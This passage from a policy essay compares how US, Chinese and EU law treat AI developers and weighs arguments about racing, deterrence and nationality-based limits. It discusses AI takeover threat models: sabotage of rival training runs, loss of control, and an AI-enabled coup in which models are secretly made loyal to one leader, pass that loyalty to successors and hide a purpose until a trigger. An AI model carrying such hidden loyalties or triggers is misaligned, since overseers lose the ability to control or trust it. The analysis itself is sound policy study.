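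Those duties would apply to Alibaba and DeepSeek at home, so Beijing sees some danger in Chinese AI. But *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business news site Caixin (财新网), notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. Beijing has also not publicly withheld a Chinese model for being too capable. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," according to jacquesthibs. If the new law lets officials delay such a model because of the risk of losing control of it, that will be much clearer evidence of Beijing's concern than an essay.

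The US and Chinese governments have at least started to discuss the problem. 凤凰网 reports that they agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they would "do some joint guardrails," but China's account of the meeting gave few details.

### Why Europe depends on American developers

European governments use American AI partly because there are few European alternatives. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market in 2025, so a European company that avoids American models may still run its software on American-owned servers.

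The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, gives American authorities access to some European data. It requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if they store it abroad. If a German engineer uses an American chatbot whose developer stores her conversations in Frankfurt, an American judge could issue a warrant for them in a criminal case. If the developer complied without a basis in an international agreement, it might break European data protection law.

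Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is broader. It lets American intelligence agencies require communications providers to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year, but agencies do not need a warrant for each target, of which there were about 292,000 in 2024. A developer that stores users' conversations would probably count as a provider.

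In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring data to the United States, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection. A replacement took effect in 2023 and survived a challenge in a lower EU court in 2025. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he said it had not happened. US officials similarly argue that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data through TikTok and DeepSeek.

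Europeans also worry that Washington could cut off their access to American technology. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The worry grew in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in a dispute over Greenland.

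Mythos exposed the same problem with AI itself. The partners Anthropic named when it launched Mythos Preview were American organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, but a bank in Frankfurt had no right to use it. The June export controls then applied even to citizens of America's European allies, who lost access to Fable 5 because of a problem they had no part in.

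### Europe's sovereignty measures

The European Union has responded with money, purchasing rules and tighter screening of suppliers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In an action plan published that April, it promised a Cloud and AI Development Act intended to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years.

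In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions. It scored bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law and foreign suppliers. This was in effect a European version of the American test for foreign control. American companies could bid but would struggle to score well on this criterion, because they can't contract out of the CLOUD Act. France went further with video-conferencing software, announcing in January 2026 that it would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams across the government by 2027.

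EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 that every member country must screen foreign investments, including American ones, in sensitive technologies such as AI. In January 2026 the Commission proposed letting the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns and exclude "high-risk suppliers" from critical infrastructure. The proposal names no country, but officials mainly had Chinese companies such as Huawei in mind. Europe therefore treats American companies as a source of dependence and some Chinese companies as a direct security risk. Several European governments' limits on DeepSeek also reflect this distinction.

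European developers still depend on American capital and chips. Mistral, the leading French developer, raised early money from American venture funds and trains its models on Nvidia chips. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) says that Europe relies heavily on American capital and imports 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia, but it gives no source for the figure. The US government could restrict those chips. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited advanced chip imports by 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, a close US military ally.

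Some European companies have turned to Chinese open-weight models to avoid relying on one American supplier, according to 周. If a French company runs a copy of Kimi on its own computers, neither the Chinese nor the US government can switch it off or demand the conversations from its developer. The company would be more exposed to US government orders if it used Claude over the internet, even though the United States is an ally. The Chinese model may still have political bias or weaker safeguards, so the company has to decide which risk matters more to it.

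### The EU AI Act applies to any developer

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has no ownership test and applies the same rules to any developer that offers a model in the EU, whether it is based in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Paris.

Among developers of general-purpose models, those whose models pose "systemic risk" have the most demanding duties. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it.

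Under the EU law, the Hangzhou company and the San Francisco company in the earlier example would both have to notify the Commission of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, as would Mistral if it trained the same model. Treasury's current rule uses the same 10²⁵ threshold but bans American investment only if the developer is Chinese. DeepSeek's V3 falls below both thresholds.

The duties began in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the European market.

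Few European companies train models this large, so American developers bear much of the cost of complying with the law. American critics object that a law can be neutral in its wording and still fall mostly on foreigners, but a European developer that caught up would face the same duties. Enforcement is a more serious weakness. OpenAI has European offices and customers that it wants to keep, while a Chinese developer that publishes a model for free download may have neither. The law requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets or business there.

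The law is neutrally worded, but it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so European governments can still choose military suppliers by nationality. A developer that gives a model only to partners outside Europe may also have no duties under the law, which would limit what the EU could demand over a system like Mythos Preview.

### What each government can make a company do

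| Government | Main legal powers | Known use | Can a company resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Intelligence, cybersecurity and investment laws, plus informal pressure | Ended Meta's purchase of Manus and punished Didi | It can object, but courts give little protection |
| United States | CLOUD Act, Section 702, export controls and the Defense Production Act | Collects foreigners' messages and restricted Fable 5 | Yes, in court, and sometimes successfully |
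| European Union | AI Act, data protection and competition law | Fines large technology companies | Yes, in EU courts |
| EU member countries | National surveillance, policing and emergency supply laws | The Netherlands took powers over a Chinese-owned chip maker | Yes, in national and European courts |

American companies have resisted government demands with mixed results. Yahoo challenged a surveillance order under the law that preceded Section 702 and lost in 2008. It complied after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the case stayed largely secret until 2014. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms even after Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and it has since won in one court and lost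 in another.

There is no comparable public case of a Chinese AI developer defeating an intelligence agency in court. This suggests that an American developer has a better chance of refusing to help an agency and of telling the public that it refused. It does not show how often agencies ask for help, since both governments keep such requests secret. The American developer's better chance of refusing is less reassuring for Europeans whose messages Section 702 covers, because American constitutional protections mostly do not extend to foreigners abroad.

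The EU has no intelligence service that could force a developer to spy, and its treaties leave national security to member countries. But since August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has been able to order any company that offers services in the EU, including an American developer, to produce electronic evidence, wherever the company stores it. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The orders are for criminal cases, and a judge must approve any that seek the contents of messages, so they resemble orders under the CLOUD Act more than those under Section 702.

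Member countries can act more forcefully. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to give itself a veto over important decisions at Nexperia, a chip maker based in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner. It said it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left European carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia had factories in both Europe and China, and neither government could control the whole company.

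## Should a developer's nationality decide? The arguments

American rules give great weight to a developer's nationality, while the EU AI Act gives it none. The better approach depends partly on what one expects highly capable AI to do. People who mainly fear that China's army will get it first want American developers to stay ahead. If the main fear is that superintelligence will escape human control, a laboratory in San Francisco is as worrying as one in Hangzhou.

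### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a democratic lead in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing decades of military research into a few years. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what such a lead can do. The American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers over Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear-armed country, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones might find and disable its nuclear weapons.

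If Aschenbrenner is right, who holds the system matters more than anything else about it. A dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries, and nobody could overthrow him at home if his soldiers and police were obedient robots. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes. His argument doesn't depend on American values being better, and he writes that he doesn't know what the right values are.

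He also argues that a lead would make AI safer. A country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can stop for six months to check that it can control its systems and still be ahead when it resumes. Once it had clearly won, the United States could offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they accepted safety rules, much as it once offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build a bomb.

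Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) uses similar reasoning to support requests to the US government. It describes two possible futures. In the first, the US tightens chip controls, stops Chinese developers from copying American models and promotes American AI abroad, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US does little and Chinese developers stay a few months behind, close enough for China to gain a military advantage by adopting AI faster. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

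Anthropic would profit from all of these policies, which would weaken cheaper competitors and help it sell abroad. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a reply in a Chinese state newspaper, compares Anthropic's paper to a lobbying document and says that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. The newspaper isn't neutral either, since the Chinese government wants the chip controls lifted. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to be careful with the parts of its argument that outsiders can't check, such as the forecast that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Anthropic's case for democracies is also awkward because the company has taken money from an Emirati state fund.

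Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answers Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding studied how more than ten earlier technologies spread and found that countries took decades to make full use of them. Electricity changed armies slowly, mostly through communications, transport and supply. He expects AI to take a similar course because organisations have to change how they work before a better model helps them much. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of the code, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's bad work. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of some months in 2028 decides very little, and the risk of pushing China to make its own chips matters more.

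Ding's history is a better guide to AI's use in supply depots than in hacking. The National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of its announcement. A lead in AI could therefore matter quickly in cyberattacks, though it would take longer to matter almost everywhere else. One of Ding's readers also objected that he barely considers the possibility of AI speeding up its own development, which electricity never did.

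Ding doubts that a larger American lead would make AI safer, though his evidence is thin. He cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors sometimes make a race safer, but that result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's margin. A more practical problem with Aschenbrenner's safety margin is that American developers also race each other. If the United States is two years ahead of China but Google is two months behind OpenAI, OpenAI still can't stop for six months without falling behind Google. The country could use its lead for safety only if the government imposed a rule on domestic companies that made them all slow down together.

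### A project that endangers everyone

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same belief that superintelligence could be decisive, but concludes that trying to get it first would be reckless. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They argue that a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have a reason to stop the project, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The government wouldn't need to know which was more likely.

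The government would also have the means to disrupt a rival's AI development. Spies could identify the most important data centres, and hackers could covertly interfere with a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the government could attack the cooling or power supply more openly and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They don't think a country could escape it by moving its computers underground, because underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

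This argument applies equally in every country. An American official willing to sabotage a Chinese project has to expect a Chinese official to be willing to sabotage OpenAI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat all countries alike. They want to keep chips from terrorists and hostile small states, and to make more chips in America. But they reject the idea that an American monopoly would be safe because it was American.

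They also worry about how much risk a government would accept to win. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton said that a chance of more than three in a million of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. In an AI race, officials who fear defeat might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

The weak point is the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is hard to mistake for something else, while a large training run looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or a superintelligence. A government might strike on a false alarm, or wait until its rival had copied the finished model to a dozen other sites. Bombing a data centre in Texas could also start the war the threat was meant to prevent, so an American president might not believe Beijing would do it. Hendrycks and colleagues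 propose inspections and agreed rules about escalation to reduce these problems, but those measures require some of the cooperation that the standoff was supposed to replace.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) is more hopeful about cooperation. It argues that to win the race, a country would have to avoid provoking an attack, keep control of a hastily built system, and stop the few people in charge of it from taking over the country. If all three are unlikely, racing is a bad bet even for the leader. The essay concludes that the United States and China are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other was doing so.

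Some invented payoffs show how much depends on the value of winning. Suppose each government gets 4 points if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back, and suppose that racing alone is worth 3 points:

holding back = 4*p*

racing = 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone is worth only 1 point, because of sabotage and loss of control, holding back is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. The more dangerous the race is, the less sure each side has to be that the other will hold back, so imperfect inspections may be enough. But if racing alone is worth 5 points, as Aschenbrenner would probably say, racing is better at every value of *p*.

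In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what holding back would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building. The model in the earlier example, trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, would be at 24 times the limit whether its developer was in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

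The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working.

Nationality would still matter under this agreement. Members would deny chips to countries that refused to join, and might disrupt projects there. A developer's treatment would depend on whether its government had accepted the limits, a decision the government could change.

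Aschenbrenner replies in Situational Awareness that nobody would keep such an agreement. He argues that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a country gained little by secretly building a few more. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find secret projects because leading models need thousands of specialised chips. They concede that the agreement has no political support yet, that the United States would give up its lead, and that some of the monitoring could help authoritarian governments.

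Their proposal also contains a good argument against acting alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American worried about loss of control can therefore agree that every developer is equally dangerous and still oppose strict limits that apply only to American ones.

### The foreign threat as an argument against rules at home

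Fear of China also affects how governments treat their own companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers down considerably, and winning adds more security than careless development takes away.

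He thinks all three are doubtful. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in about a year. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models and thieves steal secrets, so a country that gives up safety rules may gain a lead of only a few months. He also argues that clear rules can help companies, because they know what to expect. A written testing rule would probably have cost Anthropic less than the improvised export order of June 2026 did.

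Companies' responses to the White House's 2025 request for advice on its AI plan fit much of Abiri's account. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state rules could weaken national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable models and mentioned global competition. Two months later, the House of Representatives voted to block most state AI laws for ten years, but Congress did not enact the ban.

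Anthropic's advice fits less well. The company talked about American dominance and asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. A year later, Anthropic argued that a close race makes governments afraid to regulate, so a secure lead would make safety rules easier to pass. This argument is almost the reverse of the Regulation Sacrifice. It is convincing only if companies accept rules once they are ahead, but American developers were ahead in 2025 when OpenAI and Google asked for relief from state laws.

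Abiri finds a milder version of the same reasoning in Beijing. When officials completed their 2023 rules for generative AI, they kept the political controls but dropped the draft's general licensing requirement to support the industry.

The companies can fairly reply that a foreign threat can be real even if a lobbyist finds it useful, and that wanting one national law is different from wanting none, although OpenAI's proposed substitute was voluntary. Abiri's evidence on the lead is also from early 2025, and later government tests have found larger gaps. Most importantly, his argument is about deregulation at home, so a government could accept all of it and still stop Chinese companies from buying advanced chips.

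### A seizure of power at home

Limits on foreign developers do nothing about dangers from inside the country. Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines one such danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025): a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a government, including a democratic one. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try.

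The paper starts from the fact that even dictators need helpers. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can resign or talk to a newspaper. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, that leader would no longer have to persuade anyone. For example, a president might buy robot soldiers designed to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict.

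A company's leader could act more secretly by telling the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next model loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors until one of them controlled weapons. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide a purpose until they see a particular signal. Or a few people could keep the best model for themselves and use it to plan a coup or break into military systems. They would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

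If the United States were two years ahead of everyone else in AI, whoever seized power there might also be able to dominate the rest of the world. The lead that protects Americans from China would therefore make a coup at home more damaging. Forethought recommends that governments avoid putting all advanced development into one project unless they need to, and that they buy military AI from several suppliers.

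Forethought also recommends that developers use the terms of their government contracts to stop officials from using AI for a coup. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit's majority treated a developer's ability to restrict what its model does for the government as a supply chain risk. A company that followed Forethought's advice could therefore lose its Pentagon business. But the Pentagon also has a point, because a company that can switch off the army's AI has a dangerous power, and its chief executive is one of the people Forethought worries about. Enforceable contract terms would be safer if Congress wrote them, since neither the president nor the company could then change them alone.

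The main reply, which Forethought itself acknowledges, is that such a coup would require AI far beyond today's, in institutions that have handed over a great deal of work to it. Courts, elections and a free press also make a coup harder in the United States than in many countries, and one could argue that in China a single party already holds the power a coup leader would want. That is a reason to prefer that a democracy builds the system first, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer unsupervised, because those protections work only if judges, legislators and journalists can find out what the developer is doing.

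### How restrictions could make China more dangerous

Scholars of international relations describe a "security dilemma" in which one country arms itself out of caution, its neighbour takes this for preparation to attack and arms too, and both end up less safe. Critics of the AI race think something similar is happening between the United States and China. In their account, Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears a Chinese military advantage. Beijing concludes that Washington wants to keep China weak permanently, so it funds its own chip industry and tightens its control over Chinese AI developers. American officials then cite that control as proof that Chinese companies are dangerous.

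Some of this has happened. China responded to American lists with its own, restricted minerals that American weapons makers need, and reportedly told leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Each step made it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together on safety. Ding argues in ChinAI that export controls could also make it harder to use features built into chips to check compliance with any future agreement, because the controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips and away from ones that others can inspect.

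On this view, officials also have some choice about what they treat as a threat. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945. American leaders seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but not in the Gulf War of 1991, although the weapons had become no less powerful. Governments could try to make other acts unacceptable, such as publishing a model that can help make a biological weapon. When DeepSeek released R1, much of the American reaction concerned the company's nationality. Fewer people objected that anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, as they could with Meta's Llama.

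Even if the United States achieved dominance in AI, that might not bring safety. The country had no serious rival in the 1990s but could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A country that relied on its AI lead to impose safety rules on the world might have to threaten war to enforce them.

The strongest objection is that the rivalry came before the restrictions. China set up its national chip fund and adopted its policy of military-civil fusion years before the main American controls on AI chips, so it is hard to believe that kinder treatment would have kept Beijing from pursuing military AI. Restraint by one side can also fail badly if the other takes advantage of it. But the security dilemma only requires that restrictions make the rivalry somewhat worse, even if neither side is innocent, and officials can take that into account by choosing narrow restrictions.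 A limit on very large numbers of chips is easier to explain to Beijing as a safety measure than a ban on investing in Chinese shopping chatbots. Trade limits and cooperation can also coexist, as they did in 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit while the United States still controlled exports of military technology.

### Four dangers and what nationality changes

People on different sides of this debate often mean different dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between the dangers of rival states, terrorists and loss of control over AI, and Forethought adds the seizure of power at home.

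| Danger | What it mostly depends on | How much nationality matters |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile use by a state | Which government can command the developer or steal its work, and what that government wants | A great deal |
| Misuse by outsiders, such as criminals and terrorists | The model's safeguards and whether anyone can download it | Little, once someone has tested the model |
| Loss of control | The system's abilities and the developer's precautions | Hardly at all for the danger itself, but a great deal for who can inspect the developer and stop it |
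| Seizure of power at home | Who commands the most capable systems inside the country | A great deal, with domestic developers and officials as the main concern |

Nationality is most useful for judging the risk of hostile use by a state, because governments differ in what they can force a company to do and in whether the company can refuse. But Aschenbrenner warns in Situational Awareness that Chinese spies could steal a finished model from an American laboratory with poor security. If that happened, years of limits on DeepSeek would have achieved little, and a rule requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to guard their models better would have done more to keep superintelligence from the Chinese government.

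A developer's nationality is at best a rough guide to how easily outsiders can misuse its models, because safeguards differ a good deal between Chinese developers. Officials who can test a model don't need to infer its safeguards from the developer's nationality.

A developer's country affects only how a government can respond to the risk of losing control of an AI. American courts lack power over Moonshot, which is a sensible reason to limit its access to chips in advance. But legal power over OpenAI does nothing for safety unless officials use it to supervise the company.

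### How the answer changes with loss of control

The numbers below are invented to show how someone could accept the same facts about China but favor a different policy because they take loss of control more seriously.

Suppose an American official compares three policies over ten years. With "foreign limits", the government keeps chips and money from Chinese developers and does not restrict American ones. With "common rules", it drops the limits based on nationality and requires every developer within its reach to show that it can control its systems before training larger ones. With the third policy, the government keeps the limits and adds the requirement. Each percentage is an invented probability of that kind of disaster.

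| | Foreign limits | Common rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile use by a state | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Misuse by outsiders | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Seizure of power at home | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Loss of control | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Total if loss of control is as bad as the others | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| Total if it is twice as bad | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Total if it is five times as bad | 30 | 24 | 20 |

To get the totals, the official multiplies the chance of losing control by a weight, *w*, and adds the other three chances:

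foreign limits = 10 + 4*w*

common rules = 14 + 2*w*

In this example, common rules halve the chance of losing control but make hostile use more likely, because Chinese developers catch up. If losing control is no worse than the other disasters, *w* is 1 and foreign limits are better. The two policies tie when *w* is 2, and common rules are better when it is higher. Scher and colleagues would choose a very high *w*, because they think humanity could probably survive the other disasters but not losing control.

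Aschenbrenner would dispute the last percentage in the first column. He expects a country with a comfortable lead to use some of that lead to improve safety. If American developers did that without any rules, foreign limits would also reduce the chance of losing control to 2 percent. The total would then be 10 + 2*w*, which is 4 points better than common rules whatever the value of *w*. So the weight matters only if leading developers don't slow down on their own.

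The evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview but released a model of the same class two months later, and OpenAI pressed for a quick release of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Doing both has the lowest total in every row, but this result depends on the invented numbers. They are based on the assumption that rules at home would shrink the United States' lead only slightly, raising the chance of hostile use from 4 to 6 percent. If the rules eliminated the lead, the chance would be 10 percent and doing both would be no better than common rules alone. An official who favours the combination therefore needs to know how much a particular safety rule would slow American developers.
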